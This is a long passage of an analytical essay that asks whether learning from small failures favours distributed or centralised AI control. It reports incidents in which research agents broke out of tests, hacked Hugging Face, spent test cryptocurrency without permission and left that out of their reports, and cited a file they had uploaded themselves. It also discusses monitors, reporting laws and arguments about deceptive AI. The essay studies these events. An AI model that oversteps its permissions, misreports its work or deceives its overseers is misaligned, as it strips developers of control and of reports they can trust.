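The list is certainly incomplete. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). By the state's count, only 27 of these incidents were public (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The state's figure of more than 80 is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob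 Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

### What changed, and what happened again

OpenAI withdrew the cyber test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, although it found one more copy still in use six days later. In August it announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. Both companies resumed most of this work after adding controls.

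Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mostly when staff used them for coding, and much less during research. It now aims to have automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of every model that can use tools. OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alarm to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors would have caught most of its incidents, but one kind of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5.

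The incident of 20 September tested the new controls. An agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. In July, hundreds of agents had taken part, and OpenAI had needed twelve days after they reached the internet to understand what they had done. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a failure and had kept it much smaller, but had not prevented it. The response still had to wait for people, as it did at the Dutch institute that agents attacked that month.

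OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a product costs the company more than adding a monitor.

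OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. British nuclear operators must give the regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe to run. OpenAI's condition is similar because it also requires confidence in safety before work continues. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the safeguards were enough, and in June its staff had decided that a test could continue after it set off an alarm.

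OpenAI has also made public reporting more regular. On 16 September it published a framework under which any employee can flag misbehaviour by a model, along with six reports. The oldest case was from October 2025, when a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within twelve (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). These targets do not cover the most serious failures, because complex cases have no deadline, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of them (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)).

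New cases have continued to appear. In October, an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

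The developers fixed problems within weeks, far faster than the slowest English hospitals did before WannaCry, but they were much slower to notice the problems. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and seven to find the one from January. Even the fixes depended on public embarrassment. In June, OpenAI already had most of the information it would have in late July, but it shut the model down only after an outside company had been harmed. NASA had treated the shuttles' loose foam the same way.

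### Failures of other kinds

Nearly all these incidents began when a developer was training or testing an agent under reduced safeguards. All four of Anthropic's happened in exercises that one outside firm had built. The record of US airlines suggests that repeated incidents of one kind are less informative than the same number of varied ones. Eighty escapes from OpenAI's tests might teach a great deal about such escapes but nothing about how a thief would copy a model's weights.

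Two failures came closer to the other dangers. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an engineer then working at OpenAI with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Employees had warned for years that the company's security was lax enough for foreign governments to obtain details of its technology, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion and before it disclosed the device. A burglar hired for a security exercise cannot imitate an insider who stays long enough to plant a recorder.

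The other failure was in the filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' conversations, 133 million in all, as it disclosed that August (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap is a precursor to the plague that advocates of central control fear, because it removed one of the defences that would have to fail for such a plague to happen. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to want such help. A missing filter does not set off an alarm or leave a victim, which may be why this gap lasted eleven months.

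### Where the reports go

Two public collections let people study AI failures as a whole. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports from the public, mostly news articles, and its editors group them by incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports of AI incidents around the world.

Both can contain only what somebody has reported. Anthropic's January incident could not have appeared in either until September, and the more than fifty OpenAI cases that California says are still private cannot appear at all. News articles also tend to describe what happened better than why it happened, and another developer would need to know the cause to correct the same fault. A rising count may mean only that people have started looking. Many of the disclosures of July to September 2026 concerned events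 from months before, so the number of incidents by date of publication rose sharply, though the number of failures may not have.

Governments have begun to require reports as well.

| Law | Status | Deadline | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
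| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Similar incidents |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and disruption of critical infrastructure |

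These laws mostly cover failures that have already done grave harm. The Hugging Face intrusion killed and injured nobody, so whether it counts under SB 53 would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. California sued under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Reports under SB 53 go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public records requests, although the office must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Other developers will therefore learn that something happened, but perhaps not enough to check their own systems for the same failure.

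Learning from incidents requires reports of small failures too, like those that aviation's confidential system collects. An AI law modeled on that system would require developers to report whenever an agent got out of a test, even if it did no damage. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety rules. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

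### Whose lessons are they?

In the argument from learning, the organisation that suffers a failure corrects its cause. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials before OpenAI asked. The maker of the server software that the agents exploited could write patches, which also help its other customers. But the main fault lay in how a few companies trained and tested their models, and no hospital, wiki or government department can correct that. In its complaint, California objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these companies' experiments, much as Short objected to Wildavsky's sums.

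OpenAI's leaders favor the distributed approach. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and they compare AI safeguards to the seat belts and better roads that made it safe enough for everyone to drive (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). But no customer could use the model behind the July intrusion, and OpenAI was supposed to be keeping it away from everyone else. The incidents are therefore better evidence about small central facilities than about many separate defenders, and they show that such a facility can have frequent bounded failures of its own. It is harder to tell whether those failures foreshadow a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

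Supporters of central control could argue that rival companies in a hurry make poor guardians, and a single authority with no product to sell might have stopped the test on 27 June. But people with no product to sell can also be careless, as the guards at Y-12 were when they silenced an alarm without looking outside.

Having several developers helped in one way. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four failures that had gone unnoticed for as long as seven months. If one authority had held all the models, no second company would have been prompted to check. This is distributed learning, but among perhaps half a dozen organisations that use similar training methods and so are likely to share faults.

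Outsiders helped because they had access to evidence. The Nightingale Collective could study the wiki because its edit history was public, and Hugging Face could trace the intrusion in its own records. The agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's internal systems, and if they had gone no further, nobody outside the company would have had anything to examine.

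## What if the first catastrophic failure cannot be corrected?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI shut its models down, Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and METR read the notes the agents had left. The argument from learning assumes that people can respond like this after every failure, since its sixth premise is that no failure along the way is irrecoverable.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Losing a car is a recoverable harm to one person, while genocide is an irrecoverable harm to a whole people. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with irrecoverable harm, by either wiping out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limiting what that life could become. An irrecoverable failure therefore does not have to kill everyone. Bostrom thought humanity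 could recover from a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, but not from a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

People learned to cope with epidemics and industrial accidents because these happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom wrote of existential risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People therefore have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before anything goes wrong.

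His earliest example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but until they knew it, testing the bomb meant risking everyone's lives. They could not find out by trial and error, so physicists such as Hans Bethe settled the question by calculation. No current theory of AI models is good enough for a similar calculation.

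Bostrom's point leaves open whether people could learn about an existential disaster from smaller, earlier failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that they cannot learn enough.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. He set out his argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), which MIRI hosts on its website. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Alignment means giving an AI aims that do not conflict with people's. The argument has five steps:

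1. Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone.
2. Below that level, people can watch faulty systems misbehave and correct them. Above it, the first sufficiently bad fault leaves nobody to correct it.
3. Developers therefore have to train and test AI below the dangerous level and hope that its good behaviour carries over.
4. Some faults will not appear below that level, or will return above it after developers have corrected them.
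5. Developers cannot stay below the level forever, because somebody else will cross it. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so his argument allows for learning from small failures. It depends mostly on steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 is hard to dispute. No developer can train an AI by letting it try to kill people and penalising the attempts. A good record in tested situations sets no upper limit on failures in untested ones, as with the Sizewell B tests.

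For step 4, Yudkowsky points out that an AI has no reason to seriously consider overthrowing its operators until it expects to succeed, so it may first face that choice when it is already dangerous. Another example is an AI that appears well behaved to deceive its developers. With no other information, he guesses that this fault would appear about midway through the sequence of faults, so half of them would emerge only after the AI had begun to hide things. Researchers could try to provoke the later faults early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, provoke each one and find corrections that still work in a much stronger system.

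He also expects AI's abilities to grow so quickly that many safeguards could fail at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution, which selected people for having surviving children, but the people it produced became clever enough to invent contraception. He says this is the only example we have.

Yudkowsky does not think any of this is impossible to solve. He expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

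He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says it includes a science-fiction story about how the disaster might happen. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* summed up the argument as a gap between Before, when people can observe their failures and learn, and After, when "failure kills the observer". Even if that gap is crossed gradually, the lessons still need to carry over. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

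### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about it beforehand, and he thought Yudkowsky often confused these claims. "AGI Ruin" distinguishes them in its passage about gathering information, but a reader who remembers only the slogan could easily believe both.

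Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually increase, so good behaviour would not have to survive one large jump in ability. He thinks training would select against an AI that concealed its abilities, because training rewards impressive results. People would then see systems do slightly less impressive things before any could build the weapons in Yudkowsky's scenarios. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

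Christiano responds to the guess about hidden faults by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they have lost regardless of what else was hidden. If they solve it, they can see the remaining faults and work on them. So the order in which faults appear would make little difference to the overall odds of success. This seems right, except that researchers have less time to correct faults that become visible late.

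He conceded that companies can probably sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thought that AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it within years, possibly months. He described the existing plan as roughly learning a lot about the problem if it turns out to be real, and improving the methods along the way.

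The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that critical tries, where failure would be irrecoverable, are common. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting that it contains no deadly poison, and would not live to learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. So the fact that a failure would be irrecoverable is not evidence that it is likely.

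People have also got some very difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. Astronauts practised where mistakes were less dangerous, and two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew to within about 16 kilometres of the Moon's surface. NASA also learned from a smaller disaster. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, which led engineers to redesign the spacecraft's hatch.

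The rehearsals worked because practising does not change the Moon's gravity. Carlsmith thinks the worry about first critical tries matters most if AIs actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 are good evidence of how clumsy agents behave, but they provide very little evidence of how an agent would behave if it waited for a better opportunity.

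### Learning by releasing

OpenAI's release policy assumes that developers can learn a lot from each system about the next. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to think of AGI as a sudden jump from toy problems to changing the world. Developers who expect a jump can learn only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems and had adopted what it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. This is Wildavsky's trial and error, with the developer as the learner.

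OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It expected that it might have to keep some models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the policy subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). But the first such evidence might be an irrecoverable failure. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely.

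A 2026 case gives both sides some support. OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

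The failures were bounded, and staff corrected them before the model reached the public. But a more able model also brought faults that the existing tests missed, as step 4 predicts. The lesson came from a few people using the model inside one company, so it supports releasing in stages much more strongly than wide access. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

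### Small jobs before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would stop a dangerous system long before it could do irrecoverable harm. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody would let an AI make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they say, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

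An AI that deceives people would pass these tests by doing the small jobs well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception, and that the defences outside the model would still be in place.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years before any impact. Nobody yet knows how to measure what a strong AI would do if it could prevail over humans, without putting it in that position.

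In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, challenges the assumption that organisations adopt AI cautiously. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence from hospitals and courts, while the least cautious adopters will set the pace. In July 2025, for example, the social network X released an untested update of its Grok chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours before X briefly took it offline. The heaviest early users will be AI companies, which face little regulation.

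The Grok episode also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument a little, since the fault was so obvious that people noticed it within hours. The intrusion into Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because no customer had tried the research model behind it on small jobs. Trials by cautious buyers cannot prevent damage that a model does during its developer's own tests.

### Irrecoverable failure under either arrangement

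Advocates of central control usually cite the possibility of an irrecoverable failure as an argument against distributed defence. If any of a thousand organisations can start a plague, lessons from their earlier mistakes may come too late. But a model inside a single central facility might also escape and defeat attempts to stop it, or a faction might seize the facility and use it to rule permanently. Under either arrangement, the worst failure would not have happened before, so neither past intrusions at the organisations nor the facility's clean record would show how likely it was.

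The number of attempts favours the facility. Suppose that a developer has a 10 per cent chance of an irrecoverable failure when it first builds an AI above the dangerous level. If one authority does this once, the risk is 10 per cent. If six developers each do it and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

If all six use the same training methods and share the same faults, the figure could be as low as 10 per cent. An authority with no rivals could also spend more time preparing.

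Keeping power balanced is a reason to distribute defences. Carlsmith argues that people should try to prevent any AI from ever being able to take over the world by itself. They could do this by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. This is easier if many organisations have good defences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that central control encourages developers to hand safety decisions to the models, give them more access to sensitive data and build large organisations of AI agents under the developer's own control. They think this increases the danger that central control is supposed to contain.

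Yet defending against a superhuman AI hacker may require a superhuman AI. If hospitals and banks depend on AI guards, those guards together could become powerful enough to take over, even if no single one could. Carlsmith thinks AIs are likely to reach that point if development continues unabated. The guards might coordinate, or a war might give many of them the same opportunity at once. As with Butler and Finelli's three voting programs, a record of the guards failing separately would not show how likely they were to fail together.

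The risk of an irrecoverable failure also reduces the value of everything else that people learn. Suppose that the thousand organisations need ten years to cut their intrusions from fifty a year to forty. If the world's risk of an irrecoverable failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance that anyone will benefit from the full improvement is about 90 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the chance is about 35 per cent. A small difference in this risk between the two arrangements could therefore matter more than preventing ten intrusions a year, and no one has measured the risk for either.

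### The anthropic shadow

A clean record might be even weaker evidence of safety than it looks. People can only read a record if they survived what it describes, so no record they read will include a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argued that this makes historical records understate the risk of the worst disasters.

Suppose a thousand planets like Earth each have an even chance of a giant asteroid impact during some long period, and an impact prevents intelligent life in nine cases out of ten. The 500 planets without an impact all develop historians, and so do 50 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 planets with historians have a crater, so the historians would estimate the risk from their records at about 9 per cent, when it was 50 per cent.

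More generally, let P be the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that observers exist despite it. The share of records that show the disaster is PQ / (1 − P + PQ), so the true risk is higher by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

In the example, this factor is 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and readers seem to learn nothing from a record with no failures. If so, the rule of three would be useless for irrecoverable failures.

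The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argued that the missing histories do not bias estimates the way survivorship bias does, because survival is itself evidence of lower risk. Suppose that a thousand worlds each have a 1 per cent risk of a fatal disaster per century, and another thousand each have a 50 per cent risk. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer worlds still have people in them, and about one of the dangerous worlds does. Someone who started with no idea which kind of world she lived in, and then read a clean record, should be about 99.9 per cent confident that she lives in a safer one. This holds even though she could never have read a record of her own extinction.

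The asteroid example seems to show otherwise because it assumes that the true risk is 50 per cent in every world. If the risk varies between worlds, the more dangerous ones produce fewer historians, which offsets the bias. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with the example of a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

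Christopher King argued in *Anthropically Blind* (2023) that the anthropic shadow makes people's choices inconsistent, because before a danger they would plan to treat survival as a sign of safety, but after surviving they would refuse to. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change this estimate much, but warned that there is no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced.

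Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, especially about events that happened before anybody existed. For AI, that dispute matters less than the shortness of the record. People existed before the first AI models, so their survival since then counts as ordinary evidence. But the four years since the release of ChatGPT are consistent with a risk of up to about 53 per cent a year. The models of those years were also weaker than the ones Yudkowsky fears, so there is no record for the stronger ones.

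### Whether correction is fast enough

Even if weaker models can teach people what they need to know, people have to learn it in time. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months for cyber tasks, using an 80 per cent success rate. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the task lengths of the newest models are harder to estimate.

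The table shows how much longer those tasks would become during some of the delays in 2025 and 2026.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days, the median time to patch a listed flaw in Verizon's data | 1.4 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 87 days, Moody's median for flaws that attackers were already using | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| About seven months, for Anthropic to notice its January incident | 5 times | 3.4 times |
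| Eleven months, while Anthropic's contractors had no bioweapon filter | 14 times | 7 times |

A model that can work on tasks twice as long does not necessarily have twice as many ways to fail. Many fixes to servers and passwords also remain useful after the model is replaced, but lessons about a model's own behaviour probably go out of date faster. Anthropic was already testing more capable models by the time it discovered its January incident.

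By Little's law, a result from the study of queues, the average number of uncorrected failure modes in a steady state equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time to correct one. If twelve appear each year and each takes three months to correct, an average of three are open at any time. If the rate doubles to 24 a year, defenders have to correct each one in six weeks to keep that average at three. If they cannot correct 24 a year, the backlog keeps growing.

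People have only until models reach the dangerous level to learn from smaller failures. Suppose that level is tasks 16 times as long as today's models can manage, a factor invented for illustration. Models would reach it after four doublings, which take 356 days at METR's rate and 16 months at the slower one. If people need two months to notice a failure, find its cause and test a correction, they get about six or eight rounds of learning before then. If they need seven months, they get one or two. Nobody knows whether task length is the right measure of danger.

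The doubling time could also shrink. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years of its 2025 essay. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but points out that a continuous slope can still be steep, as Mount Everest's is. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 89 days, infinitely many doublings would fit into 890 days. Real progress would hit some limit first. AI could also speed up the corrections, as Christiano hopes, but in 2026 many of them still had to wait for people.

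The alternative is to slow the development of AI, which gives people more time whether a single authority or rival developers control it. A single authority could decide to do this alone, while rival developers would have to agree and trust one another to comply. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems get closer to improving themselves.

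## When does learning make the distributed arrangement less harmful?

The comparison of fifty intrusions a year with one disaster a century used only yearly averages. The value of learning also depends on how fast people correct faults, how many years they have, and what else can go wrong in the meantime. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate which of these matter most.

### Fifty ways to fail

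Suppose that the organisations have 50 failure modes between them, such as weak passwords or an unpatched mail server. Each mode strikes at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average, and does one unit of harm each time. The organisations therefore start with ten failures a year. If nobody corrects anything, the harm over thirty years is

N × r × T = 50 × 0.2 × 30 = 300 units.

Now suppose that people correct each mode the first time it strikes, and that it never comes back. This is the assumption behind the bound on reliability growth. Each mode can then do at most one unit of harm, and the chance that it has struck by year T is 1 − e^(−rT). The expected harm is

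N × (1 − e^(−rT)) = 50 × (1 − e^(−6)) ≈ 50 units.

By contrast, a central authority has no small failures, but each year it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. The chance of a catastrophe within thirty years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 2.96 per cent, so the expected harm is about 296 units.

Without learning, the two arrangements do almost the same amount of harm, at 300 units and 296. With learning, the organisations do about a sixth as much harm as the authority. Only the corrections differ between the two cases, so they cause the change.

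The organisations still do much less harm than the authority in two cases where correction is imperfect. Bishop and Bloomfield allowed for faults that people cannot diagnose from one failure. If each strike has only a one-in-three chance of leading people to the cause, the harm rises from 50 units to about 130. If people always find the cause but the average correction lasts only five years before somebody undoes it, the harm is about 162.

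However, the authority's 296 units of harm are an average of two very different outcomes. In about 97 of every 100 thirty-year histories, the authority does no harm, and people in those histories would conclude that central control was the better choice.

### When both sides can cause a catastrophe

So far the organisations cannot cause a catastrophe, which is the most generous assumption in the model. Suppose instead that they have a yearly risk q of the same 10,000-unit disaster. They do less harm than the authority only if

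50 + 10,000 × (1 − (1 − q)^30) < 296.

This leaves at most 246 units for catastrophes, so the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years must be below 2.46 per cent, which requires q to be below about 0.083 per cent a year.

The authority's risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year. Even after learning all they can from small failures, the organisations must have a lower risk than that to do less harm overall, because they also cause 50 units of ordinary harm. Learning about small failures can only bring the break-even risk closer to 0.1 per cent. The table shows the effect for catastrophes of different sizes.

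| Harm done by a catastrophe | Break-even yearly risk if nobody corrects small failures | Break-even yearly risk if people correct each mode after one strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | None, since the organisations already do more harm | 0.083 per cent |
| 100,000 units | 0.090 per cent | 0.098 per cent |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.0990 per cent | 0.0998 per cent |

If a catastrophe causes a million units of harm, learning still prevents 250 units of ordinary harm, but this is trivial next to the 29,569 units of harm expected under the authority. The comparison then depends almost entirely on which arrangement is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

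Nobody could measure such a small difference in risk. By the rule of three, an arrangement would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that its yearly risk was below 0.1 per cent, and distinguishing 0.083 per cent from 0.1 per cent would take far longer.

### When lessons carry over

Learning matters more if the corrections for small failures also make catastrophes less likely. Suppose the organisations start with a catastrophic risk of 0.2 per cent a year, twice the authority's. A share s of that risk comes from the same 50 modes and disappears as people correct them. The rest has other causes, so correcting small failures does not reduce it.

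After t years, the fraction of modes that nobody has corrected is e^(−rt). The yearly risk of a catastrophe is therefore

0.2% × [(1 − s) + s × e^(−rt)].

To get the total over thirty years, the part that does not transfer counts for all thirty years. The part that does transfer shrinks quickly, and adding it up gives (1 − e^(−6))/0.2, or the equivalent of about five years at the starting risk. The cumulative risk is

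H = 0.002 × [30 × (1 − s) + 5 × s],

and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If s is 70 per cent, for example, H is 0.002 × (9 + 3.5), or 0.025, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 2.5 per cent. Catastrophes then contribute about 247 units of expected harm. Adding the 50 units from small failures gives 297, almost exactly the authority's total.

| Share of catastrophic risk that transfers | Chance of a catastrophe in thirty years | Organisations' expected harm | Authority's expected harm |
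|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 632 | 296 |
| 40 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 442 | 296 |
| 70 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 297 | 296 |
| 100 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 149 | 296 |

In this case the distributed arrangement does less harm only if s is high. If small failures revealed four of ten equally likely routes to disaster, as in the earlier example of transfer, the organisations would do about 50 per cent more harm than the authority. At that level of transfer, they would do less harm only if their initial risk were below about 0.12 per cent. Even complete transfer leaves a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, nearly all of it in the early years, before people have corrected most of the failure modes.

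The model also assumes that all 50 modes strike equally often, which makes transfer look easier than it probably is. Suppose instead that half of them strike 0.38 times a year and the other half 0.02 times, or once in fifty years, so that the average is still 0.2. The organisations then suffer less ordinary harm, about 36 units, because many of the slow modes never strike. But if every mode accounts for an equal share of the transferable risk, the slow modes' share persists for decades, and s has to exceed about 97 per cent.

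The records of mines, refineries and reactors don't give a value of s for AI. People correct the failure modes that occur often, so the benefit of learning depends on how much of the catastrophic risk comes from those modes.

### When new ways to fail keep appearing

The fifty modes in the model are a fixed list, but new software and new uses bring new faults. Suppose that ten new modes appear each year. At the start, ten of the 50 modes strike each year and people correct them. New ones replace them, so there are always 50, and the harm over thirty years is

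10 × 30 = 300 units.

The organisations correct every fault the first time it causes a failure, yet the harm is again the same as if the list of faults were fixed and they had learned nothing. If nobody corrected anything, the faults would accumulate and the harm would reach 1,200 units. But an observer would see ten failures every year and might conclude that nobody was learning.

With a new modes a year, the harm is

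a × T + (N − a/r) × (1 − e^(−rT)).

With five new modes a year, the organisations do about 175 units of harm. They do less harm than the authority as long as fewer than about 9.8 new modes appear each year, assuming again that they cannot cause a catastrophe.

New failure modes do more damage if they create new routes to catastrophe. If each new mode adds as much transferable risk as people removed by correcting an old one, the organisations' risk stays at 0.2 per cent a year however large s is. Their total is then 882 units, compared with 296 for the authority. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for faults in passwords and servers, but it may be close for faults in the models themselves.

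### What the model leaves out

The model treats failures as independent. Correlation alone does not change the average harm, because a year's ten failures would still add up to ten units if they all happened on one day. The average rises when simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, as when a hospital cannot send its emergency patients elsewhere because its neighbours' networks are also down. Suppose that one shared flaw has a 10 per cent chance, over thirty years, of causing a simultaneous failure that does 2,500 units of harm. This would add 250 units to the organisations' expected harm and eliminate their advantage.

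Correcting one failure mode may lead deliberate attackers to exploit the others more often. If the list of modes is fixed, the harm comes sooner, but each mode still causes harm only once and the total stays near 50. Attackers do lasting damage by inventing new modes, which raises a, or by saving their best method for a single large attack. An unused method causes no small failures, so patient attackers also lower s.

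The model assumes that the central authority never improves. If honest exercises halved its risk from the start, its expected harm would fall from 296 units to about 149. The organisations would still cause less expected harm if they could not cause a catastrophe, but their break-even catastrophic risk would fall from 0.083 to 0.033 per cent a year. If exercises cut the authority's risk to a sixth, the organisations would have no advantage at all.

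The authority could also learn from research, without any failures. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled an AI developer that spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. In this scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 8 per cent, even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as Gan's baseline assumes. At full speed the chance is 75 per cent, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters estimate a far lower risk.

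The 8 per cent depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that lessons from weaker models still protect stronger ones. When Gan assumed that half of this knowledge is lost as abilities rise, the plan needed research to be more productive than the baseline. The central arrangement therefore also depends on lessons transferring between models. In Gan's model, a pause in which nobody learns anything makes matters worse, because the existing system stays dangerous for longer.

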